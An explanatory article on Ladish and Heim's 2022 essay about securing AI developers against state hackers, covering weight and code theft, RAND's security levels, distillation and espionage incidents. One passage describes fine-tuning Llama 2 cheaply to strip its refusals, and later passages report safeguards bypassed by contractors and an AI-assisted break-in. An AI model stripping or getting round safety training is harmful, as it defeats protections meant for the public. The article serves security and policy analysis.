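# Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim on information security for AI and the long-term future

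## What did Ladish and Heim publish, and what does it claim?

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* is a 2022 essay by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim about computer security at organisations that develop advanced AI. At the time, Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Heim worked on AI policy at the research group GovAI. They published the essay on 2 May on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. It also appeared on LessWrong, a related forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Ladish and Heim expect government hackers to target whoever is developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. They argue that keeping those hackers out could make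 human extinction less likely.

They make a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. In their summary, they write that limiting what advanced attackers can break into "could reduce existential risk", the risk of human extinction or another permanent disaster for humanity. Later they write that safe paths to aligned AGI, meaning AGI that does what its developers intend, "will require extraordinary information security effort". A reader could accept the weaker claim and still rank security well below other work. The stronger claim makes security necessary for success, because a careful developer could do everything else right and still fail if someone less careful copied the results.

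Ladish and Heim use the definition of information security from NIST, the US government's standards body: protecting information and computer systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". This covers more than keeping secrets, since an intruder who alters a company's training data without copying anything has also breached its security. But the essay is almost entirely about intruders who steal information.

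Thieves can target an AI developer's source code or its model weights. The source code consists of the programs and methods the developer uses to train and run its models, and the weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. Anyone who gets the weights and has enough computing power can run the model immediately, while a thief with only the source code still has to pay for a training run. Ladish and Heim did not discuss why this difference matters in 2022, but Ladish emphasized it two years later.

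### The authors

Ladish came to the subject after working as a security engineer at Concur Technologies, leading security at the cryptocurrency company Reserve, and then starting his own security consultancy. He had also spent a couple of years working on catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. That background shows in the essay's ranking of dangers, which puts AGI first and biotechnology second and omits nuclear war. His EA Forum posts include a 2020 piece titled *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*.

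The essay describes Ladish as a member of "the security team at Anthropic", but in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled that the team had been only him and Ben Mann, both part time. Mann also gave feedback on the essay. Ladish did the security work through his consultancy, Gordian, according to the Foresight Institute's biography, *Jeffrey Ladish*. He left Anthropic later in 2022, so his 2024 remarks about the company are an outsider's, as he pointed out.

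Ladish now directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do in hacking, deception and persuasion, and builds demonstrations for policymakers and the public. The Foresight Institute lists a second talk of his from 2024, *AI Threat Models, Hacking, Deception, and Manipulation*.

Heim came to the subject through hardware, having studied computer engineering. In the essay he says he had a long-standing interest in security and some experience as a research assistant on wireless and networked systems, but had never held a full-time job in the field. An early OECD.AI profile, *Lennart Heim*, lists "security of AI systems" and the role of computing power in AI among his research interests. Computing power became his main subject. He co-founded Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, and later led the team working on computing power at the AI centre of RAND,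 a US policy research organisation. He has since left RAND and works in Washington as an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy. GovAI's page *Lennart Heim* lists him as an adjunct fellow.

Heim's later work relates indirectly to the essay's theme. He has written on US export rules for AI, including their controls on model weights. In his *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025) at a meeting on technical AI governance, he discussed tracking AI development and systems for checking whether states and companies keep their commitments. Ladish developed the security argument in the 2024 talk and interview, where he was not speaking for Heim. Both men wrote the 2022 essay in a personal capacity.

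### The argument in order

Ladish and Heim begin with the long-term future. They think most existential risk comes from technologies that people can develop, and that AGI stands out because it could also end such risks permanently. They write that experts who disagree about much else tend to agree that anyone building AGI should be extremely cautious. They argue that thieves are unlikely to be that careful, and that the prospect of theft adds to the pressure on everyone to hurry.

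Ladish and Heim then describe the attack surface a developer would have to protect, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Their example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The attack surface also included rented cloud machines, systems for collecting and cleaning data, systems for training and testing, and an interface through which outsiders could use the model. Each part depends on more software than one person could read. The Linux kernel alone, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code. A malicious browser plugin could copy source code from a developer's machine, and so could antivirus software.

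People are usually a weaker point than the machines. An attacker can trick a system administrator with a fake email, or talk a help desk into resetting a password. Security professionals call this social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving or pressuring people instead of breaking software.

Ladish and Heim consider defending an AI project against ordinary criminals, such as ransomware gangs, difficult but manageable. They call defending one against a state actor, a hacking group that belongs to a government or works for one, "extremely difficult". They expect states to target AI projects, most immediately for military uses. They write that the United States, China, Russia, Israel and others already act as if AI could improve their drones, submarine detection, missile detection and hacking tools. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone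 companies and stole designs. Language models might be worth stealing too, since China used automated propaganda against Taiwan's elections in 2018. Code-writing systems such as Codex and AlphaCode might also be worth stealing because they could serve as hacking tools.

The money in AI also attracts attackers. By the essay's figures, AI companies had raised $216.6 billion, including at least a couple of billion for firms explicitly pursuing AGI. Industrial espionage is especially profitable when the victim cannot easily detect the theft or enforce its rights afterwards.

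The motive for hacking that most worries Ladish and Heim is a belief that AGI itself will decide the balance of power. Governments can read about the strategic stakes in *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. A state might then fear that its rival will build AGI first, as states feared in the early years of nuclear weapons. Whether a state sends hackers depends on whether it believes AGI is decisive, even if it is wrong. Ladish and Heim allow that governments might see AGI as too distant to bother with, but they expect the companies working toward it to draw attention anyway through the useful products they make along the way.

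This is an argument from analogy, and in 2022 there was hardly any other way to make the case. The essay's examples show that states steal technology they care about, but the drone companies were not AI developers, and none of the examples shows a state stealing from a company that was trying to build AGI. Ladish and Heim were forecasting that states would come to care about AGI too.

Ladish and Heim then list past security failures, including spyware that took over iPhones without the user clicking anything and a hijacking of Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers. Next, they describe the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, which they would like more AI researchers to learn.

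The essay closes by urging people working on AI alignment and governance to build their defences now, because security is hard to add to a finished system. The cheap first steps are current devices and software, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication. Staff training and background checks cost more and involve harder trade-offs. Ladish and Heim recommend no particular controls beyond these. They care more that organisations understand the threat and spend money on security, and they invite readers who want help to write to them. They still think any organisation relevant to AGI development should have protection on a par with that of a national government.

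### Targets beyond the AI developers

That standard covers more than the few companies training large models, because Ladish and Heim expect attackers to target two other groups as well.

Suppliers are the first of these. AI developers buy their computing infrastructure and much of their software from outside vendors, and a state that cannot break into the developer directly may get in through one of those vendors. Ladish and Heim describe this as common practice among state hackers. Suppliers also have secrets worth stealing. A country cut off from advanced chips by export bans could use stolen designs to make its own. The essay's example is the chip designer Nvidia, which had recently lost internal information to a criminal group called Lapsus$. Ladish and Heim suggest that a less cautious actor with Nvidia's designs could speed up a competitor's work on AI chips.

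The other group is AI governance researchers, who study how governments and companies should handle the technology. They own no models, but a foreign intelligence service may believe that they know something about systems still in development or about their own government's plans. Ladish and Heim think the interest will be greatest in national organisations and in those with military relevance. Here too the attacker's belief is enough, so a researcher with nothing secret on her laptop can still be a target. Agencies in dozens of countries already use Pegasus, the iPhone spyware, and could use it against people in AI policy.

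This second group included a fair share of the essay's likely readers. Ladish and Heim's advice to update one's phone applied to someone at a small policy institute, who in 2022 could easily have thought of AI security as a problem for OpenAI or DeepMind.

### What the essay leaves out

Ladish and Heim want to prevent "the theft and abuse of these systems" in general. Their essay never uses the word "weights", although model weights feature in later debates. They mention stolen source code once, in the browser plugin example, and don't discuss sabotage, although NIST's definition covers it. They describe governments as attackers and as a standard of protection to match, but state no role for them in defending private companies.

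They give no probabilities either. They call state attacks "quite likely" and the risk of hacking "large", but they do not estimate how likely a theft is to end in catastrophe, or how far a given amount of security spending would lower the odds. This is a real gap because the essay's stated purpose is to get a community to prioritise information security, and it gives a reader deciding between a career in security and one in alignment research little basis for comparing them.

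Ladish and Heim say almost nothing about whether enough qualified people exist to do the work. Their essay follows up a 2019 post on security careers, and they promise a sequel on the same subject. They don't list open questions, and some of the largest came up only when readers asked. One commenter doubted that any AI developer could stop the best-resourced states from at least copying its source code. Ladish replied that this was an open question and that people should treat the possibility of secure AGI development as an untested hypothesis. His reply is more tentative than the essay, in which he and Heim call for an extraordinary effort without asking whether it could fail.

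Readers received the essay well, though on a modest scale. In early 2026, it had 134 points from forum votes, the highest score on Ladish's list of posts, and eight comments.

### The talk and the interview of 2024

Ladish returned to the subject in a talk at EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference, in February 2024, and published an edited version on the EA Forum on 18 July 2024. He said that protecting companies from state hackers was a core problem he and Heim had raised. The talk added a focus on model weights, a five-level security scale from a RAND report, and the argument that companies will not reach the top of that scale without heavy government involvement. In 2022 he and Heim had thought it likely that states would increasingly target AGI developers. By 2024 Ladish expected that some states had already stolen weights or other important secrets.

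Daniel Filan's interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) appeared between the talk and its publication, on 30 April 2024, as episode 30 of AXRP, Filan's podcast on research into AI risk. Much of the conversation is about Palisade's experiments to remove the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released to the public. Ladish also said that source code is probably even more important to protect than weights, and harder to protect, and that defenders have no good way of knowing whether their defences work. He told Filan that when he was putting controls in place at Anthropic, he wondered, "Is this working? How do we know?"

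## Why would stolen AI make a catastrophe more likely?

Ladish and Heim's argument that hacking an AI company raises the risk of extinction rests on five claims. They don't number the claims, and they argue for some much more than for others.

1. States will come to see AI as strategically valuable. Ladish and Heim argue for this at length, from military uses, industrial espionage and belief in AGI's importance.
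2. States that see this value will try to steal it. They argue for this from past thefts, such as the drone designs.
3. A thief will be less cautious than the developer it stole from. In 2022 they mostly assumed this. Ladish gave reasons two years later.
4. Theft gives the thief systems that it could not yet have built. They assume this.
5. More developers at the frontier, and the fear of theft, push everyone to hurry. They assert this without explaining how the pressure works.

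The first two claims depend on what governments believe, so Ladish and Heim would worry less about espionage if AI could shift the balance of power but no government noticed. Anyone who convinces a government that AGI will be decisive, perhaps hoping to make it careful, therefore also gives it a reason to steal the technology, an awkward consequence that Ladish and Heim don't discuss.

### What a thief would do with the safeguards

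Ladish argued in his 2024 talk that if someone stole the weights of a powerful, well-behaved model from a careful developer, the model's good behaviour would not last, because whoever holds the weights can retrain it.

His evidence came from Palisade's work on Llama 2 in 2023. Meta had put a lot of effort into training Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Ladish and his co-authors gave it a little more training, for a few hundred dollars, and it stopped refusing but could still follow instructions. He told Filan that it would then answer questions even on dangerous subjects that the extra training hadn't covered. He said this was because a model picks up dangerous knowledge from the internet during its main training, and safety training teaches it to withhold this knowledge but doesn't remove it. Filan asked why refusals are so much harder to train in than to remove. Ladish guessed that safety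 training is shallow but has to cover a huge range of requests, and said he didn't really understand why.

Ladish himself said that Llama 2 was not capable enough to help anyone do much harm, but he wanted people to know that the same thing would happen to a far more capable model. He did mention that some developers were starting to do safety work during the main training run. If a model was never trained on instructions for making a pathogen, a thief has none to uncover, although a thief with the right material and enough computing power could still train the model on them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) still recommends preventing theft. It says developers should stop both people and AI systems from stealing their critical software if AI reaches the point where it could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities.

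A thief also needs a motive for removing safeguards. Ladish thought that safeguards usually reduce performance, and that a thief, who steals because it is behind, will want that performance back. He called this "a very specific story", and he doubted that anyone would align an AGI through this kind of training. His broader and stronger point was that most plans for handling dangerous AI rely on the developer's patience. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have human-level AI systems do alignment research, but the same systems could work on making AI more capable or serve a government's strategic ends. Ladish doubted that an actor under enough pressure to steal them would hold back from those uses. He also expected the people willing to steal models to be the kind who take risks with them.

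This is plausible, but Ladish offers no cases to support it. A government might be careful with a stolen system because it wants its weapons to obey it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study posted on the EA Forum, describes how Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the bomb data their spies brought them. The project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. But the scientists were checking that the bomb would explode, and a stolen AI system could pass that sort of check and still be dangerous in ways its new owner had never looked for.

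### Weights and source code

A thief can use stolen weights immediately. Someone with GPT-4's weights, for example, could have opened a rival service. By contrast, Ladish told Filan, China stole plans for the F-35 fighter but couldn't just 3D-print the aircraft, because manufacturing it takes a lot of knowledge that the plans don't contain.

Ladish still tends to rank source code above weights, because he expects the greatest danger to come from whoever builds the next, more powerful system. A careful developer with a very capable model might decide not to build a more powerful one until it knows how to do so safely, which could take a long time. Someone who steals only the weights gets the developer's existing model, but someone who also steals the code and training methods can go on to build a more powerful one.

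Code is also harder to guard than weights, partly because many more employees need to read and change it, and partly because it is smaller. Ladish credited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, with the idea of severely limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, while a hundred megabytes of code would take about 13 minutes. These sizes are only illustrative, and a thief could compress the weights to get them out sooner, but a security team would still have weeks to notice that theft, compared with minutes for the code.

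### What the thief still needs

Heim has studied computing power mainly as something governments could regulate, but his findings also apply to theft. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues attribute recent progress in AI largely to growth in the computing power used for training. Heim told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that chips are easier to control than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy. Advanced chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, and two people can't use the same chip at once. He guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

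If so, most of the groups that could steal a developer's source code could not have trained a leading model with it. This protection weakens as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for the same result. Stolen methods may be worth most to a country that is short of chips, because they let it do more with the chips it has.

A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could profit from selling access to a stolen model, because such a state lacks the hardware and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that was not already on public sale. The objection doesn't apply to military use, the motive that most worried Ladish and Heim, because it needs no paying customers.

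A thief may also lack skilled people. Ladish told Filan that GPT-4's weights would have helped a thief only somewhat in training a successor, which would also take the source code and good engineers. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's competitors had enough computing power and still needed a long time to match GPT-4. The study of nuclear spying makes a similar point about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't write down. Spies can't easily pass on an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, for example.

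The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that internal models designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers create the next generation of models. A stolen model of this kind would do some of the work of the engineers the thief lacks. Ladish's distinction between weights and code would then matter less, since the model could help write the code.

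### Does espionage make much difference?

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical evidence on whether theft gives a country something it could not yet build itself. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a stolen American design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so theft saved them two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it an open question whether they saved any time, because they spent so much of it checking the stolen information, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". Even a small gain may have mattered. Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought his bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

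According to the study, spying will probably matter less in AI if progress comes mainly from larger training runs, because a spy can steal an idea but not a data centre. That is a fair point about ideas, but a spy who steals a model's weights gets the results of a training run that someone else has paid for.

Some readers of the 2022 essay raised a more basic doubt about whether stealing AI research mattered much. One commenter on LessWrong didn't think state hacking was particularly relevant, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another, on the EA Forum, asked what secrets there were to keep when most researchers published their methods and outsiders had already built good versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Ladish agreed that the leading labs published a lot, and thought many of them were irresponsible to do so. He expected them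 to publish less as their systems became more powerful and the possible misuses more obvious. By June 2023, according to Wiblin and Harris, the top labs had stopped publishing their latest algorithms.

Both commenters were describing a field in which hardly anyone needed to steal, and the field has since largely changed. But secrets still spread legally. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage notes that people change companies all the time and take what they know with them. He also thinks that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, and that the leading American companies are only a bit further ahead of China's DeepSeek. If he is right, a thief gains only months. Whether those months matter depends on what the developer would have done with them. Ladish wants developers to use their lead to make their systems safe, and if the lead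 is only a few months, losing much of it would leave them too little time to do that.

### Would better security slow the race?

One EA Forum commenter pointed out that spying can also make a race safer. A developer that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners, and governments could use spies to check whether others are keeping to a treaty. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm. Ladish's reply discussed whether security against states is possible, but didn't address the potential benefits of spying.

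*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* tests the idea against two mathematical models of technological races. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile to one another, know about each other's projects and are close together in the race. Spying tends to create all three conditions. In a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, hostility is also dangerous, but a close race is sometimes safer. A hostile competitor that is far behind may abandon safety because it sees no other way to win, and stolen secrets could bring it close enough to be more careful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the extra hostility from spying outweighs this benefit.

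A reader of that study objected that even allies spy on each other, so one more discovered spy would add little hostility. The same reader questioned the value of a long lead, since a developer that cannot see its rivals doesn't know it is ahead and so has no reason to slow down. The author replied that companies could keep their techniques secret while everyone knew roughly how far each had got. This also answers the EA Forum commenter, because the calming effect comes from knowing a rival's progress, which doesn't require copying its code. In practice, though, a hacker who breaks in to look can often copy the code too.

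Better security could also speed up the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model, so good security gives states more reason to race by making winning more valuable and losing worse. The post describes this only as a plausible effect. In 2022, a LessWrong reader wondered whether the risk of theft was already deterring companies from spending a billion dollars on a single model. Companies have invested heavily in AI since then, so it can't have deterred them for long.

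The claim that theft makes developers hurry therefore has the least support of the five. Theft could speed developers up or slow them down, and nobody has measured either effect. Ladish and Heim could drop this claim and still have an argument, since a careless owner of a powerful system is dangerous even if nobody else hurries.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The US government has since accused Chinese companies of taking American AI capabilities on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This copies abilities without breaking in or taking the weights. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) acknowledge that distillation is an ordinary research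 technique. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it on American models without permission, collecting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) over millions of requests since at least late 2024.

The agencies say the companies got around regional restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and their software switched routes when an American company blocked one. The agencies think distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has made their models much quicker and cheaper to build.

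This supports the prediction that rivals would try to take what they could not yet build, but it supports the prediction about states less well. The agencies accuse companies, and say only that the Chinese government was likely aware. Most of the offences they describe are breaches of the American companies' terms of use, whereas Ladish and Heim expected government hackers.

Guarding the weights does not prevent this, because a developer has to send out its model's answers to sell them. Even the 1-megabit link in the earlier example would not help much, because a billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to about 4 gigabytes and would pass through in about nine hours. The agencies instead recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies.

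In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

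Distillation is also more limited than theft, because a company can distil only models that it can send questions to. It therefore stays behind the models that American developers have not yet released. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would have the newest system itself. The advisory is therefore a reason to add defences against distillation, but not to protect weights less.

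### Models that anyone can download

The argument about theft applies only to capabilities that closed models have and open ones lack, because anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it and remove its safeguards, as Palisade did. Meta at first offered the original Llama only to researchers who asked for it, but someone leaked the weights publicly within a couple of weeks. Meta then released Llama 2 openly. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese military already uses American open models.

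Most debate about open weights concerns misuse, especially whether a model helps a criminal more than a search engine would. Ladish told Filan that this is the right test for misuse, but that it leaves out the most important question. If companies keep releasing more powerful models, someone may eventually build AGI on top of one, or learn how to build it by studying one. He sees the same danger in stolen source code, but with open weights the developer releases the material voluntarily.

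Distillation can transfer capabilities from closed models to open ones. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and V3, and Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K2. If the American agencies are right about how the two companies trained these models, some of the capabilities the companies took from closed American systems are now available to anyone with the hardware to run the models.

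## Can an AI developer keep out a determined state?

The safety of the models a developer keeps to itself, including its best ones, depends partly on whether it can stop others from taking them. Ladish and Heim expected this to be extremely difficult. In his 2024 talk, Ladish said AI companies were not on track to prevent such theft, but he called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because solving it needs no new science.

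### The ways in

Ladish and Heim described the attack surface of a GPT-3-era project as including laptops, rented cloud machines, suppliers and staff. Some weaknesses are the developer's own mistakes, such as a misconfigured cloud machine, and others come from the outsiders who write or host its software libraries. One LessWrong commenter complained that machine-learning tools are designed especially carelessly, citing a programming notebook that accepts commands from the public internet by default. An attacker can also target staff without speaking to them, by persuading a phone company to move an employee's number to a new SIM card and then receiving the employee's login codes.

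*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a much fuller list. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 methods of attack, most of which attackers have already used. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

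RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Flawless software won't protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a less secure server, or if an administrator takes a bribe.

### Criminals and states

A ransomware gang that finds one company hard to rob can get its money from another, but a state that wants a particular company's model can't switch targets this way. A state can also use more methods, such as getting a spy hired at the company or threatening an employee's family. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods it listed feasible for state-level attackers but probably not for anyone weaker.

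States can also afford zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Ladish told Filan that a zero-day for the Chrome browser might cost a million dollars, and that each use risks exposing the flaw, which Google would then fix. He concluded that the top states can hack almost anything but have to choose their targets. RAND cautions against reasoning from such prices, because a state that already has the tools pays much less to use them again.

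In either case, a limited budget protects only the organisations that a state cares less about. Ladish expects leading AI companies to be high-priority targets for states. The companies appear to agree, since Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies.

### What past breaches show

Ladish and Heim's examples range from very sophisticated attacks to simple ones. The most sophisticated is Pegasus, the iPhone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Ladish explained that in one version, the phone received a message with a PDF disguised as a GIF and processed it without the user touching anything. A flaw in the code that read the file let the attackers build a small virtual computer out of operations on pixels and take control of the phone. The spyware then deleted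 the message. A government with a few million dollars can therefore break into a phone even if its owner makes no mistakes.

The Twitter takeover of 2020 needed much less skill. The hackers manipulated a few employees into giving up their credentials and took over accounts including those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Lapsus$ also used social engineering to get into Nvidia in 2022, and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. Ladish and Heim thought good security could have prevented these two attacks or made them much more expensive. The attacks are therefore better evidence that important companies neglect security than that attackers can't be stopped.

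In his talk, Ladish added two thefts of secrets that the US government had strong reasons to protect. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from there into others. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the government's personnel office, including security clearance applications. The CIA kept its own records elsewhere, but this gave away some of its officers who were posing as diplomats, because China could look for diplomats whose records were missing.

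A list of successful attacks can't show how often attacks succeed, because it leaves out the failures. It also leaves out successes that nobody noticed or disclosed. Ladish said that most targets on leaked NSA lists never appeared in public reports of breaches, and national security experts told RAND much the same about the top states' attacks. Outsiders can't count the missing failures, which make attackers look better than they are, or the missing successes, which make them look worse.

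The examples show that a company with money and a strong motive can still fail to keep a state out. But neither Twitter nor Nvidia had made security its first priority, so the examples don't show that a company that did would fail. Such a company would still have to stop every attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working, a state that made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

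### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably keep out. Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND thinks a developer needs to reach that level, on top of everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of attackers | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication |
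| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights kept only on servers, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies, and top states in operations they can run over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
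| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attack in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, and one corrupt administrator with access to all eight would defeat them together.

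RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Existing products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and companies that sell access to their models have to connect them to the internet somehow. RAND therefore recommended developing security hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing its weights. It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks.

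### Where the developers stand

In February 2024 Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Two months later he told Filan that he thought they would reach SL3 that year. He believed they needed SL5, and said that, according to RAND, the research this required might take as long as five years. He didn't know enough to say whether that was right, and hoped it wasn't. RAND had not yet published its full report, and in the conclusion it says only that some of the work "may require years".

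On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

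Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but an outsider can overlook weaknesses as easily as defences. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is also consistent with a rating well short of SL5. According to Faisal, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer met that standard.

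If the reviews are right, Ladish was too optimistic about SL3 but correct that SL5 was a long way off. The two companies may still have improved their security a lot since 2024. RAND defines the levels by the attackers they stop, so as criminals become more capable, a company has to strengthen its defences just to stay at SL3.

Meanwhile, the companies have more to lose. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic relies heavily on an unreleased model it calls Model 2 for its own work and has no plans to release it. A rival can't buy access to it or distil it from outside, so stealing the weights would be worth more.

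### Is it possible at all?

Several readers of the 2022 essay doubted that any company could stop the strongest states. One EA Forum commenter expected these states to get at least the source code, and thought they could do so by recruiting an insider or corrupting a supplier. The commenter suspected that only measures such as treaties or mutual deterrence would restrain these states.

A LessWrong commenter thought a developer would need a state's help, and noted that even the NSA and CIA have had moles. In the commenter's view, a truly secure developer would design and make its own hardware, and run software that it had mathematically verified. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the company could plausibly have moles. The commenter expected these measures to slow a careful developer so much that careless ones would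 get ahead.

Ladish agreed that an ordinary technology company could not keep out a major state, but thought an extraordinary effort might succeed. He wanted people to test this hypothesis because many strategies for aligning AGI would fail if nobody could secure its development, and it would be better to find that out early. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely.

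RAND's experts were just as divided. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Some called limiting how fast data can leave, the idea Ladish credited to Greenblatt, extremely useful, while others said it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. The experts agreed much more about how to stop amateurs and ordinary criminals, so their advice is least certain for capable states, the attackers Ladish and Heim worry about most.

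RAND has since applied the same approach to research know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 methods of attack and propose five levels of protection. They point out that an employee can give away some ideas in a brief conversation, and they mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people have the whole of an important idea. Keeping know-how from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. They think some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. RAND said much the same about weights in 2024, and the 2026 paper suggests that protection against top states was still mostly a plan in the middle of that year.

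### How would a company know?

A company can tell that its security has failed much more easily than it can tell that it has worked. If it has noticed no breach, it may be safe, or no state may have tried yet, or the intruders may have hidden well. Ladish calls the difficulty of telling these apart "security epistemology", and it was the only thing he had written in his notes for the interview with Filan. By contrast, an engineer who keeps a website running can check how often it goes down. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, and Ladish felt he understood what they could do, but he was much less sure about states.

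Ladish explained that a skilled intruder's malicious software, with the highest level of permission on a computer, can also see everything the user does and switch off the security programs that would detect it. Crashes or odd network traffic sometimes reveal such software, but a company can't rely on that.

A company learns little from a year in which it detects no intrusions. Suppose its security team thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has got in, and that it would notice one such intrusion in ten. If the team notices nothing all year, it should lower its estimate only to about 47%.

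A 2026 break-in at OpenAI shows how much developers can depend on outsiders to tell them about a problem. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, got in with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. A spy who found the same way in would not have reported it, as researchers in such programmes do.

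The other incident involved people who did have something to hide. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered, only after an outside tip, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for unauthorised purposes. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights.

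Companies can test their security by hiring people to attack them. RAND recommends outside testing from SL2 upwards, and at SL4 it recommends testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. But private testers can't legally bribe or threaten staff, so passing their tests doesn't show that a company could withstand a state that does. This is one of Ladish's reasons for wanting government help.

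### AI systems as hackers

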